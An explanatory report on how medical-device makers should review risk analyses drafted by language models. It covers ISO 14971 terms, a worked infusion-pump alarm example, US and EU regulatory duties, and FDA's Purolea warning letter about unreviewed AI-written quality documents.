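# Human review of AI-drafted risk analyses in medical-device quality systems

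## What a medical-device risk analysis is and how AI drafts one

A medical-device risk analysis is a written account of how a device could injure someone, how likely each injury is and how bad it would be. Manufacturers keep it in a risk management file with records of what they did about each risk, and revise it when the design changes or complaints reveal something new. The usual framework is ISO 14971, an international standard that applies to all kinds of devices from first design to disposal (Hovestadt, *Risk Management in Medical Devices and Artificial Intelligence*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) endorses the standard but does not require it (McCarty, *Med-tech industry smart move*, 2026).

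Risk analysis is slow, needs scarce experts and consists largely of reading and writing documents. Some quality teams therefore use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, to write the first draft. An AI drafting tool is software built on such a model that proposes entries for a risk analysis.

Reviewing an AI-drafted risk analysis is different from analysing the risks of AI inside a device. Some devices contain AI, such as software that marks suspected tumours on a scan, and their makers have to analyse how that AI could go wrong in use. ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), a draft companion to ISO 14971, deals with machine learning inside devices. An AI drafting tool is not part of the device, which may contain no AI at all, so the tool's errors can reach a patient only through a document, as a missing row or a wrong number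 that nobody caught.

### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971 defines a small set of terms, and most arguments in a review meeting are about them. Jos van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group behind the standard, gives the main definitions in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. A sequence of events leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation. Risk is the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

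These definitions can be read in more than one way. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, gives the example of a program that displays the wrong medication because of a bug, and a patient is harmed. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication all count as a "potential source of harm". The institute therefore reserves "hazard" for the last link in the chain before the hazardous situation, and treats the bug as a cause. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology* similarly explains that software by itself harms nobody but can contribute to a sequence of events that does. A company has to choose one convention and write it down. A language model was presumably trained on tables that follow all of these conventions, and may well mix them in one draft.

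*Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, a later version of van Vroonhoven's paper from the British standards body BSI, divides the analysis into four steps. First, the manufacturer documents the intended use: the medical purpose, patients, users, surroundings and operating principle. Second, it identifies the characteristics that affect safety, such as measurement accuracy. Third, it identifies hazards and the foreseeable sequences of events that lead from them to hazardous situations, including predictable misuse, both when the device works normally and when it has a fault. Finally, it estimates the risk of each hazardous situation.

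### One row for an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a thin tube into a vein at a set rate. If someone leaves a clamp shut or the tube kinks, the flow stops but the motor keeps pushing. Pressure builds in the tube, and once it passes a threshold, the software sounds an occlusion (blockage) alarm. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a software change that alters occlusion detection and alarm timing. The figures that follow are illustrative.

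Suppose nurses complain of false alarms and the maker raises the pressure threshold. With the old software, the tube took up 0.2 mL of extra fluid before the alarm sounded. With the new software, it takes up 0.4 mL. The alarm delay is that volume divided by the flow rate. At 100 mL per hour, the delay grows from about 7 seconds to about 14, which hardly matters. At 1 mL per hour, a rate used for some very potent drugs, it grows from 12 minutes to 24.

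| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Interrupted drug delivery |
| Sequence of events | A clamp stays shut on a line running at 1 mL per hour; pressure rises slowly; under the new threshold the alarm sounds after 24 minutes |
| Hazardous situation | A patient who depends on the drug to keep up blood pressure receives none for more than 15 minutes, with no alarm |
| Harm | Severe fall in blood pressure with organ damage (severity: critical) |
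| P1, chance that the hazardous situation arises | 1 in 2,000 low-flow infusions (0.0005) |
| P2, chance that it then leads to the harm | 1 in 50 (0.02) |
| P = P1 × P2 | 0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 infusions |

If hospitals run 300,000 such infusions a year on this model of pump, the row predicts about three such injuries a year.

P2 is well below 1 because some patients tolerate the gap, and because a nurse may see the blood pressure falling on another monitor. A column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) describes the assumption that a hazardous situation always ends in harm as a common confusion. Practitioners differ on whether to split the probability at all. BSI calls the split helpful but not mandatory. In Bills and O'Leary's *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an online exchange between two practitioners, O'Leary rejected it outright as "pedagogical and not practical" and pointed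 out that the annex containing it creates no requirements. The objection is reasonable where nobody has data for either factor. For the pump, the split still helps because engineers with complaint records can assess P1 while a clinician assesses P2, and each can challenge one number without having to argue about the product of the two.

The same blockage produces a second row in the risk analysis. When the nurse finds the clamp and opens it, the 0.4 mL stored in the tube, 24 minutes' worth of a potent drug, can run into the patient at once. One hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and each of those can lead to several harms. BSI wants each of these assessed as a separate risk, including the milder ones, because a less severe harm that happens often can be the higher risk.

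### Evaluation, control and residual risk

Risk evaluation compares the estimate with criteria the company set beforehand in its risk management plan. If the plan allows critical harm in at most one infusion in a million, the estimate in the pump's row is ten times the limit, and the team has to control the risk.

A risk control is a design feature, protective measure or piece of safety information that reduces a risk, and the standard ranks these in that order of preference. Tubing that cannot kink would be a design feature, an alarm is a protective measure, and a line in the manual telling nurses to check the clamp at low flow is safety information. Suppose the team lets the alarm threshold fall with the flow rate, so that the alarm at 1 mL per hour again comes after 12 minutes. P1 then drops to 1 in 50,000 and P to 1 in 2.5 million. The risk that remains after the control is the residual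 risk.

The team must then verify that the software contains the new rule and that the rule works. It must also check whether the control creates new risks. In this case, a lower threshold at low flow could bring back the false alarms that started this process, and nurses who hear too many alarms stop reacting to them. If a risk stays too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. After assessing the individual risks, the manufacturer must judge all the residual risks together, since many small ones can add up, and then conduct a review before the product goes on sale. Once the device is in use, the company must actively collect information that might show its estimates were wrong.

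BSI advises that when a control is always part of the design, there is no use in estimating the risk without it. Every pump of this model has an occlusion alarm, so the first estimate already assumes one. A drafting tool could easily get this wrong.

### FMEA and the multiplied score

Many engineers know risk analysis mainly as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, the team lists parts or process steps in a table, identifies how each can fail, and works forward to the effects. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst, on severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how likely the existing checks are to miss the failure). Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number. For example, a pressure sensor that reads low and delays the alarm might get 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for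 detection, which makes 120.

Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ranks. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but multiplying the scores counts it as twice as bad, which nobody has shown. A failure that could kill (10 × 2 × 3) and a nuisance (3 × 5 × 4) can both score 60. The scale is also coarser than it looks, because it runs from 1 to 1,000 but three whole numbers from 1 to 10 can form only 120 different products. A good detection score can also lower a lethal failure's rank, although ISO 14971 defines risk using only the probability of harm and its severity.

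A second weakness of FMEA is that it looks for failures, so it can miss hazards that arise when nothing has failed. In the pump example, the new software sounds the alarm after 24 minutes, exactly as specified. A team that asks only "how can the alarm fail?" may never write a row for that hazard. According to the Outsourced Pharma column, engineering analysis of faults is necessary under ISO 14971 but not sufficient. Bills, in the exchange with O'Leary, said FMEA has limited use in risk management but added that every other tool has limits too. FMEA is still common enough in the industry that Nolan and McDermott (2025) studied its limits in *Failure mode effect analysis use and limitations in medical device risk management*. An FMEA can supply causes for a risk analysis but does not replace one, and a drafting tool told to produce an FMEA will tend to list failures.

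### How a language model produces the rows

In the simplest arrangement, an engineer types a prompt that describes the pump and the software change, lists the table's columns, defines the severity levels and asks for, say, twenty hazardous situations. The model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Published texts contain plenty of material on infusion pumps, blocked lines and risk tables, so the model can produce fluent rows about occlusion within seconds. OpenRegulatory's *Risk Management With AI* advertises a product feature that does this, creating hazards, hazardous situations and harms and linking them in a table.

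The model generates probabilities the same way it generates words. Unless the prompt contains complaint data or test results, a P1 of "1 in 10,000" is based on the numbers that usually appear in P1 columns rather than on any count. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore treat generated scores as candidates for an expert to judge. The model also lacks information that only the company has, including the old and new thresholds, so it may propose "alarm fails to sound" and miss the 24 minutes.

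Retrieval is the common remedy. Software splits the company's documents into passages and turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the engineer's request in the same way and adds the passages with the closest lists to the prompt. For the pump, these might be the requirement on alarm timing, an earlier FMEA row on occlusion, the test of alarm delay and a complaint about a late alarm. The model can then propose the low-flow row, cite the documents behind it and identify an existing row that already covers part of it. Gangopadhyay and colleagues want each proposal stored as what they call a source-linked safety item, with its evidence, its assumptions and the reviewer's decision.

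Retrieval can return a superseded requirement, because an old version can match the request as well as the current one. Each retrieved passage therefore has to include its document's version and date. The search can also miss relevant passages, which leaves the model to draft without them. Some companies have little to search. Grand Avenue's *2026 Benchmark Report* (2026), a software vendor's survey with 269 responses from medical-product companies, found that 40% managed quality with general tools such as Excel and SharePoint, and 18% on paper.

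Research has leaned towards prompting alone, the simpler arrangement. Gangopadhyay and colleagues sorted 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering, across all industries, by their main method. Prompting alone accounted for 38 and retrieval for 15. Another 8 used knowledge graphs, which store causes, components and hazards as a network of explicit links, and 3 trained a model further on specialised data. The remaining 26 discussed the idea without fully building anything. Among the papers on FMEA, retrieval was more common than prompting, with 8 papers against 5. Newer systems often split the job into stages or use a second model to look for faults in the first one's output. Only a small part of this literature deals with medical devices.

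### How many quality teams do this

There seems to be no published survey of whether teams draft their risk analyses with a language model. The closest figures vary widely, mostly because surveyors asked different people about different things.

The lowest recent figure for AI use is from Sharkov (2026), whose *Quality Management Industry Report* found that 10% of 100 life-science quality teams used AI in quality operations, while another half were exploring it or would consider it. In May, Deloitte (2026) surveyed 100 medical-technology leaders who oversaw AI, and 45% had AI agents in production. But that figure covers the whole company, and deployment was strongest in areas such as IT, human resources and customer support. RAPS's *Potential to performance* (2025), a survey of more than 660 people in regulatory affairs run with the consultancy PwC, found that 45% of organisations were investing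 in AI for regulatory work. Half of those adopters used it to draft or check submission documents, and only 22% used it for compliance management, which is probably closer to work on a risk file.

Sharkov's employer sells quality software and might be expected to find more enthusiasm than that, so the low 10% figure is perhaps more believable. An 80% figure that circulates in the trade deserves less trust. King and Gangadhara (2026), in *80% of Healthcare Firms Are Exploring AI for Quality Management*, took it from a live poll at a webinar about AI, and it combines people who were implementing AI with those who were seriously considering it.

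Official adoption may also understate actual use. In a survey by the software company Greenlight Guru (2023), 28% of quality and regulatory staff already used AI tools in their daily work. One in three of the leaders Deloitte surveyed reported that people in their companies used AI outputs informally, with no updated procedure and no validation step. For example, an engineer might paste a pump description into a chatbot and copy the answer into the risk table, and the chatbot would not appear on any list of approved software.

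### Two meanings of "validation"

"Validation step" is ambiguous in these surveys. To a quality engineer, validating software means showing that it is fit for its stated use. *The validation industry in 2026* (Nagle, 2026) reports on 614 professionals who do this kind of work, 22% of whom were already deploying AI in it. In KPMG's finding that 63% of life-science leaders mandate "human validation" of AI outputs, the term means that a person checks what the AI wrote.

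Tool validation and output review are better names, because the first checks the tool and the second checks a single draft. To validate its drafting tool, the pump maker might run it on past alarm changes whose hazards are already known and count how many the tool finds. Output review happens each time the tool is used. For this threshold change, an engineer and a clinician check the 24 minutes against the test report, dispute the P2 and look for the row about the opened clamp. A validated tool can still leave that row out of a later draft, and one well-reviewed draft does not show that the tool is fit for the next change.

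## What device law and standards require of the people and the record

Device law in the United States and the European Union makes the manufacturer responsible for a risk analysis and requires qualified people to do the work, whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft. Validating the AI tool or reviewing its output does not change who is responsible.

A regulation binds every manufacturer it covers. A standard is binding when a regulation incorporates it and, in practice, when a company has written it into its own procedures. Guidance is not binding, but an assessor who knows it will expect a company to have a reason for departing from it.

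### Part 820 and the standard inside it

The main US text is Part 820 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, now called the Quality Management System Regulation. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) rewrote it to bring US requirements into line with those of other regulators, mainly by incorporating ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. That standard has had the force of law since 2 February 2026, according to *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), FDA's manual for its investigators.

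The current US regulation on device quality systems, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), incorporates only ISO 13485:2016 and the vocabulary clause of ISO 9000:2015, not ISO 14971. Clause 7.1 of ISO 13485 requires a manufacturer to document one or more processes for risk management and to keep records of the work, but does not prescribe a method. ISO's guidance on ISO 14971, which India has republished unchanged as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), confirms that a company can meet the risk requirements of ISO 13485 by applying ISO 14971.

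Most companies take that route, which makes the voluntary standard hard to ignore. Under FDA's manual, investigators judge design work by whether the company's procedures are adequate and whether the company followed them. If a pump maker's procedure calls for an analysis "in accordance with ISO 14971", an investigator can check whether the analysis meets that standard.

Part 820 has no provision on AI or on how a company produces a first draft. Its design and development requirements apply to all makers of class II and class III devices, including infusion pumps, which are class II. They also apply to a company that only writes the specifications and pays someone else to build the pump. Failure to comply makes a device legally "adulterated", even if it has injured no one and has no visible defect. FDA can then act against the device and any person responsible for the failure to comply.

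### What an FDA investigator does with the risk file

Until February 2026, FDA investigators followed the Quality System Inspection Technique. Under the manual that replaced it, they read the manufacturer's risk management documents throughout the inspection and use them to decide what else to examine. The manual groups the requirements into six areas, such as change control and management oversight. If a company has an acceptable record, the investigator picks at least one topic from each area, but if it has no inspection history, the investigator works through a longer fixed list that includes the planning clause, 7.1.

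At a public town hall in April, FDA (2026) said investigators may ask for risk management files, including the analyses that identify hazards and harms, and for evidence that the risk controls exist and work. Investigators choose records based on the product's risks and their own experience, not by statistical sampling. Records of a change to the alarm on a pump that delivers potent drugs are an obvious choice, so a company can't count on a weak AI draft going unnoticed among hundreds of routine documents.

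FDA investigators can now also read management reviews, internal audits and supplier audits, which the old regulation exempted from inspection. If an internal auditor found engineers pasting chatbot answers into risk tables, investigators can read that finding and ask what management did about it. Companies do not have to rewrite records from before February 2026, but investigators may read those too.

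The manual gives examples of serious findings that should lead to "Official Action Indicated", the worst of three inspection outcomes. One is the failure to establish a risk management process. Others are a design change made without first adequately evaluating its risks, and a decision not to investigate that relies on underestimated or outdated risk information and leaves harm uncontrolled. Another is the failure to feed user feedback, such as the nurses' complaints about the pump's false alarms, into risk management. These examples concern serious, systemic or repeated failures. One missing row would rarely qualify, but a procedure that regularly allows drafts through without competent review could.

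Under the manual, investigators may not write inspection observations about the adequacy or safety of a particular design. An investigator could not formally cite the pump maker on the grounds that a 24-minute alarm delay is too long, but could cite it for having no record of the clinician's review that its procedure calls for. The evidence that an AI-drafted analysis was reviewed is therefore at least as exposed to inspection as the content of the analysis.

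The content of the risk analysis matters more when a manufacturer decides whether to notify FDA of a change, because companies often rely on that analysis to decide. A manufacturer must notify FDA before marketing a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the draft lists only "alarm fails to sound" and nobody adds the longer delay at low flow, the pump maker may wrongly conclude that it has nothing to submit. If a change appears to have needed a new clearance or approval and the company submitted nothing, investigators following the manual start from the worst classification.

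Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved private auditor conducts one audit of a participating manufacturer for several regulators, including those of Canada and Australia. FDA accepts the audit reports in place of its own routine inspections but can still inspect for cause.

### Who counts as competent

Clause 6.2 of ISO 13485 requires people whose work affects product quality to be competent through education, training, skills and experience. Clause 4.3 of ISO 14971 requires people who do risk work to be competent for their tasks and, where appropriate, to know the device, its use, the technology and the analysis technique. The company must keep records that show this competence.

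The Bureau of Indian Standards text includes a table of the people who may be involved and what each should know. Engineers should know how the device works, medical experts should know how it is used and what harms it could cause, and post-production staff should know about complaints and adverse events. Everyone who reviews or approves a record needs expertise in the area they review. In the pump's row, an engineer can approve the 24-minute delay and a complaints specialist can approve P1, but P2 needs a clinician. A quality manager who signs for all three because the risk table looks complete does not meet this expectation.

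Competence also includes knowing which probabilities no one can estimate. The same text distinguishes random faults, such as a worn part, from systematic faults, such as a software error that appears whenever certain conditions coincide. A company can estimate a probability for many random faults, but there is no agreed method for systematic faults, and the text advises manufacturers to concentrate on preventing them. If a draft gives a software bug a probability of "1 in 100,000", a competent reviewer should ask where the figure came from before discussing whether it is too high.

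FDA expects a company to evaluate whether its training worked, using a method that fits the risk. A simple check may be enough for low-risk tasks. For higher-risk work, a quiz may not be enough, so speakers at the town hall suggested supervisor evaluations, skill assessments or practical demonstrations. Reviewing AI-drafted risk analyses for an infusion pump surely counts as higher-risk work. A reasonable demonstration is to give a reviewer a draft with a known hazard removed and see whether the reviewer notices.

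The company does not need a second risk management file for this training. FDA distinguishes formal risk management for products, under clause 7.1, from the general duty in clause 4.1.2(b) to take a risk-based approach to the quality system. To meet the general duty, a manufacturer can refer to the product's existing risk documents, decide how much training the work needs, and record the decision.

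### Naming the people who did the analysis

Clause 5.1 of ISO 14971 requires the record of a risk analysis to identify the device, the scope and date of the analysis, and the people and organisations that carried it out. Before language models, naming the people was a formality because they were the ones who had met to do the analysis.

If an AI tool drafted the analysis, entering only the tool's name would not meet the clause, because a tool is neither a person nor an organisation. Naming the vendor would not meet it either, because a company that sells general drafting software has not analysed this pump. A manufacturer may give risk work to outside consultants, but according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text it should then document the competence required and the evidence that the consultants have it. If the vendor did offer the analysis as a service, the outsourcing and purchasing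 clauses of ISO 13485 (4.1.5 and 7.4) would apply too.

The people named in the record therefore have to be employees or qualified contractors, but it is harder to ensure that they did the work attributed to them. Suppose an engineer types a prompt, copies twenty rows into the table and corrects the spelling. If the record names her as the person who carried out the risk analysis, it is inaccurate, because she only formatted the tool's output. If she checked each sequence of events against the design, rejected some rows, added one for the opened clamp and got a clinician to assess the harm, the entry is accurate, even if the tool wrote most of the sentences.

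ISO 14971 does not expressly require disclosure that AI wrote a draft. Recording the tool and its version as a method used in the analysis is still sensible. A later reader can then tell which rows to revisit if the tool has a recurring fault, and the list of people involved does not credit them with the tool's work.

### Management, review and approval

Under clause 4.2 of ISO 14971, top management must provide adequate resources, assign competent people and define a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. It must also review at planned intervals whether the risk management process is still suitable. The Bureau of Indian Standards text includes the effectiveness of the procedures in that review. Switching from team workshops to AI drafting changes the procedure considerably, so managers who approved the software purchase without examining its effect on the analysis have not fully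 met this duty.

The company must set its criteria for acceptable risk in the approved plan before the assessment, so that the results cannot influence them. A prompt that asks the model to list the pump's hazards, score them and propose acceptance criteria reverses that order.

Clause 4.4 requires a risk management plan. The plan states who has the authority to review and approve risk decisions, how and when reviews take place, and who must attend. A company that uses an AI drafting tool can use this plan, rather than a separate AI policy, to require that a clinician review every severity rating and every P2.

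Before the device goes on sale, clause 9 of ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) requires the company to review how it carried out its risk management plan. The standard calls the result of this review the risk management report. The reviewers, whom the plan must identify and who must have appropriate authority, must confirm that the company implemented the plan, that the overall residual risk is acceptable, and that the company has a way to collect information once the device is in use. Approving each row separately does not replace this judgement on the whole analysis. For a change to a pump already on the market, clause 7.3.9 of ISO 13485 also requires the company to review the change, including its effects on risk management, and approve it before implementing it.

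Clause 4.2.4 of ISO 13485 separately requires someone to review a document for adequacy and approve it before issue and again after any revision. Until an AI draft is approved, it is working material, and nobody should base a test plan or design decision on it. Clause 4.2.5 requires records to stay legible and retrievable, with any changes identifiable. Electronic signatures are subject to additional rules.

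ISO 14971 requires the risk management file to link each identified hazard to its analysis, evaluation, controls and residual risk. A drafting tool can fill in these links quickly, and the result looks thorough, but the links cover only hazards already identified. If the draft omits, for example, the dose that rushes into the patient when the nurse opens the clamp, no link is broken and the file passes a completeness check.

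### The European Medical Device Regulation

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) binds manufacturers directly and requires them to establish, document and maintain a risk management system throughout the life of each device. It prescribes largely the same steps as ISO 14971, which remains voluntary.

If a manufacturer follows the European edition of the standard, authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). According to NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR*, a consultancy's guide, that presumption does not cover the first two general safety and performance requirements in the regulation's Annex I. Where the standard and the regulation differ, the regulation prevails.

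The second of those requirements is that manufacturers reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. In the pump example, the flow-dependent alarm threshold brought the risk below the company's limit, so a model that has learned from typical risk tables will probably mark the row "acceptable, no further action". For the European market, the team still has to consider whether another control, such as kink-resistant tubing, could reduce the risk further, and record its answer.

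The MDR also requires a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This must be a human being with either a relevant degree and at least one year of experience in device regulation or quality systems, or four years of such experience. A small company may use an outside expert who is permanently available. Among other duties, this person must ensure that the company draws up the technical documentation, which includes the risk analysis, and keeps it up to date. The regulation does not require this person to check every row, but it does mean that a named person has to be satisfied with how others check them. A drafting tool that engineers use informally and without this person's knowledge is therefore a problem for the engineers and for this person.

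### What notified bodies expect and what they say about AI

Notified bodies, many of them private companies, assess most medium-risk and high-risk devices before they can carry the European CE mark. Their association, Team-NB, merged more than twenty guides from individual members into its *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026). The general instructions in this guidance apply to a file however the manufacturer drafted it.

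Several of those instructions are relevant to weaknesses of AI drafting. Notified bodies want test protocols and reports linked to the identification numbers in the risk assessment, so that an assessor can see which evidence supports which control. They warn manufacturers that information repeated in several documents, such as the intended use, can become inconsistent when someone updates only one of them. Incomplete submissions, poor structure and inconsistent information are among the most common causes of delay. An AI tool that retrieves an old requirement, or rewords the intended use each time it mentions it, creates such inconsistencies. The guidance is advisory, and each notified body can ask for more.

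A panel at the RAPS Euro Convergence conference in Lisbon in May 2026 discussed AI-written files. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reported that an audience member described a case in which a manufacturer uses AI to write its conformity documents, the notified body misses an error in them, the product gets its CE mark, and something bad happens. The audience member asked who is legally responsible for the AI's error.

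Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer who moderated the panel, replied that responsibility still lies with the human who decided what went into the submission. Tom Patten of the notified body GMED pointed to Article 10 of the MDR, which requires manufacturers to confirm that their documentation is accurate. He added that AI errors are another kind of error to look for, and that people tend to do what is convenient. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, another notified body, said AI was no excuse for laziness. He said people must make the decisions and base them on the actual documents, not on an AI summary.

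The three conference speakers' answers fit the text of the regulation, though they are not a formal position of all notified bodies and do not bind courts. The regulation assigns duties to manufacturers and qualified people and has no category for a responsible tool. Vollebregt made the same point about notified bodies' own work, where the law is still "based on qualification of people and not qualification of AI models". He also expects that manufacturers' and notified bodies' systems may one day settle simple administrative matters between themselves and pass the rest to humans. Deciding whether an infusion pump's risks are acceptable seems unlikely to count as a simple administrative matter.

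Notified bodies are adopting AI too. TÜV SÜD has an internal system that checks whether files are complete, compares blocks of text for consistency and recognises references to standards. GMED is working towards similar uses. Vollebregt has noticed that some auditors' questions have become more polished and more numerous, which he takes as a sign of AI. Assessors will therefore probably find contradictions more often, but these checks are unlikely to find a missing hazard, because a file that omits one can still pass them.

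### Does the EU AI Act reach a drafting tool?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has an article on human oversight that applies to high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice problems and override or stop them. People sometimes cite the article as the reason a human must review AI-drafted quality documents.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under listed EU laws and needs outside assessment. The MDR is one of those laws, so AI that controls the pump's alarm could well qualify. Or it can serve a purpose on a separate list, which includes uses in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement.

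An internal tool that drafts risk analyses ordinarily fits neither description, because it is not a device and drafting risk documents is not on the list. The Act's definition of a safety component covers components of a product or an AI system, and the drafting tool is not part of the pump. The best argument for including the tool is that the definition covers components whose failure endangers health, and a bad risk analysis can endanger health, but the tool would still have to be a component. The oversight article therefore does not apply to it, though the device rules and standards already described still make human review necessary.

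Although the high-risk rules do not apply to the drafting, they could apply if the company used the tool's logs and an AI system to score how well individual engineers review drafts. The list of high-risk purposes includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance.

The Act's provision on AI literacy is broader. As enacted, it required companies that provide or use AI systems of any risk class to take measures so that their staff understand those systems well enough, and it has applied since February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage literacy, and postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Legislation amending the Act followed in 2026, so a company should cite the consolidated text in its procedures, not the 2024 version. These changes make little difference to the drafting tool,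 because it is outside the high-risk category and the competence clause of ISO 13485 calls for trained reviewers in any case.

### Where the standards stop

The device standards do not yet deal with AI as an author. The current edition of ISO 14971 dates from 2019, before language models could write a plausible risk table, and ISO confirmed it without revision in March 2025. Part 820 cites the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, so any AI provisions in a later edition would not bind US manufacturers until FDA amended the regulation.

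ISO/TS 24971-2, the companion to ISO 14971 on machine learning inside devices, does not cover AI used to draft risk analyses, and it excludes large language models. It is therefore the wrong document for a manufacturer to cite as the basis for its drafting procedure.

*Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), from FDA's device centre, says its recommendations can apply to AI and machine learning tools that a company uses in its quality system. The guidance concerns confidence in the tool and does not specify who must review a particular draft. It is advisory, but the duty to validate such software is binding. FDA's first warning letter on AI-written quality documents, sent to a company called Purolea, is based on drug rules.

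American and European readings of device law and standards do not bind regulators elsewhere. A company that sells in Britain, Canada or Australia should check the current position of the MHRA, Health Canada or the TGA, respectively, before relying on them. Documents from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators, and from AAMI, a US standards body, are advisory unless a regulator adopts them.

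### The duties side by side

| Duty | Source | Binding or advisory | What it means for an AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document a risk management process and keep records | ISO 13485, clause 7.1, through Part 820 | Binding in the US | The written procedure should describe how staff use the tool |
| Use competent people and evaluate their training | ISO 13485, clause 6.2; ISO 14971, clause 4.3 | The first is binding in the US; the second is voluntary | Engineers, clinicians and complaints staff each review what they know |
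| Identify who carried out the analysis | ISO 14971, clause 5.1 | Voluntary, but a company must follow its own procedure | Name the people who did the analytical work; record the tool separately |
| Provide resources, set the acceptance policy and review the process | ISO 14971, clause 4.2 | Voluntary, as above | Managers review the effect of AI drafting; the model does not set the limits |
| Review the execution of the plan before release | ISO 14971, clause 9 | Voluntary, as above | Authorised people judge the whole analysis, including overall residual risk |
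| Approve documents before issue | ISO 13485, clause 4.2.4, through Part 820 | Binding in the US | The draft is working material until someone approves it |
| Evaluate design changes before implementing them | ISO 13485, clause 7.3.9, through Part 820 | Binding in the US | The team assesses the new alarm delay before releasing the software |
| Maintain a risk management system and reduce risks as far as possible | MDR, Article 10 and Annex I | Binding in the EU | "Below the limit" does not end the search for further controls |
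| Have a person responsible for regulatory compliance | MDR | Binding in the EU | This person must know how the company drafts and checks its risk file |
| Submit a consistent file with tests linked to risks | Team-NB | Advisory | Check versions, repeated wording and links to evidence |
| Ensure human oversight of high-risk AI | EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems only | Does not ordinarily reach an internal drafting tool |
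| Support AI literacy among staff | EU AI Act | Depends on the text as amended in 2026 | Train reviewers anyway, because ISO 13485 requires competence |
| Establish confidence in quality-system software | FDA's software assurance guidance | Advisory; the underlying validation duty is binding in the US | Validate the tool as well as reviewing each draft |

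## The first FDA warning letter on AI-written quality documents, and the drug-manufacturing rules

The first company FDA warned over AI-written quality documents made drugs, not devices. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, sold homeopathic products such as "Dermveda Extra Strength Shingles Relief". Investigators visited its plant from 28 to 30 October 2025, and FDA issued the warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April.

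NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts Purolea's as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Purolea's letter was about using AI to do a company's quality work. The earlier letters were about whether an AI product was itself a medical device, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

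In a warning letter, FDA sets out its findings about one company and asks for a reply, in this case within 15 working days. A company that ignores the letter risks seizure of its products or an injunction. The letter is not a rule or a court judgment and binds nobody else, but it shows how the agency reads its existing rules.

### What FDA found at Purolea

The firm told investigators that it used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the standing instructions for making a batch.

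FDA wrote that a company using AI this way must check that the documents are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. It cited Purolea's failure to do so as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c). *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, from the consultancy The FDA Group, explains that this paragraph requires a drug maker's quality unit to review and approve all procedures and specifications. The duty is the same whether a person or an AI drafts the documents.

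FDA treated the failure to review the AI-written documents as a violation without giving an example of a wrong limit or a bad instruction in them. A pump maker that skipped its review therefore could not defend itself by showing that the draft was good.

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, or evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. FDA bases that requirement on 21 CFR 211.100. When the investigators raised it, the firm said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told" it. FDA recorded this as an example of overreliance on AI.

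Most of the letter concerns ordinary failings. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant. The firm released products without testing them for microbes and accepted its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that they were reliable. Its quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. By the time of the letter, Purolea had stopped making drugs.

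Nichols (2026) argues in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech* that the underlying problem was the company's lack of a functioning quality unit, and that it tried to use AI in its place, rather than a failure of AI itself. Nichols works for Greenlight Guru, which sells quality software to device makers and has an interest in that reading, but the list of failings mostly supports it. A company with a working quality unit would probably have had someone who knew about process validation. The case can't show how a competent team would fare with a drafting tool, because Purolea had no such team.

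### The missing review and the missing requirement

Releasing unreviewed documents and relying on a tool to know the law are separate faults that need different remedies. If a quality manager at Purolea had read every page the agents wrote, corrected each limit and signed, that would have satisfied 211.22(c). The manager might still not have learned that the firm had to validate its process, because every page can be correct when none covers validation. To find the gap, the manager would have had to list what the regulation requires and look for each item in the documents. Similarly, the risk analysis in the pump example can lack the row about the opened clamp even if every row it contains is correct.

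Nobody outside the firm knows what the agent wrote. The only evidence is Purolea's own explanation, and FDA published no prompts or logs. The agent may have left validation out of an answer that called for it, or nobody may have asked about it. A good current model would almost certainly answer correctly if asked outright whether a US drug maker must validate its process, but the user has to know enough to ask.

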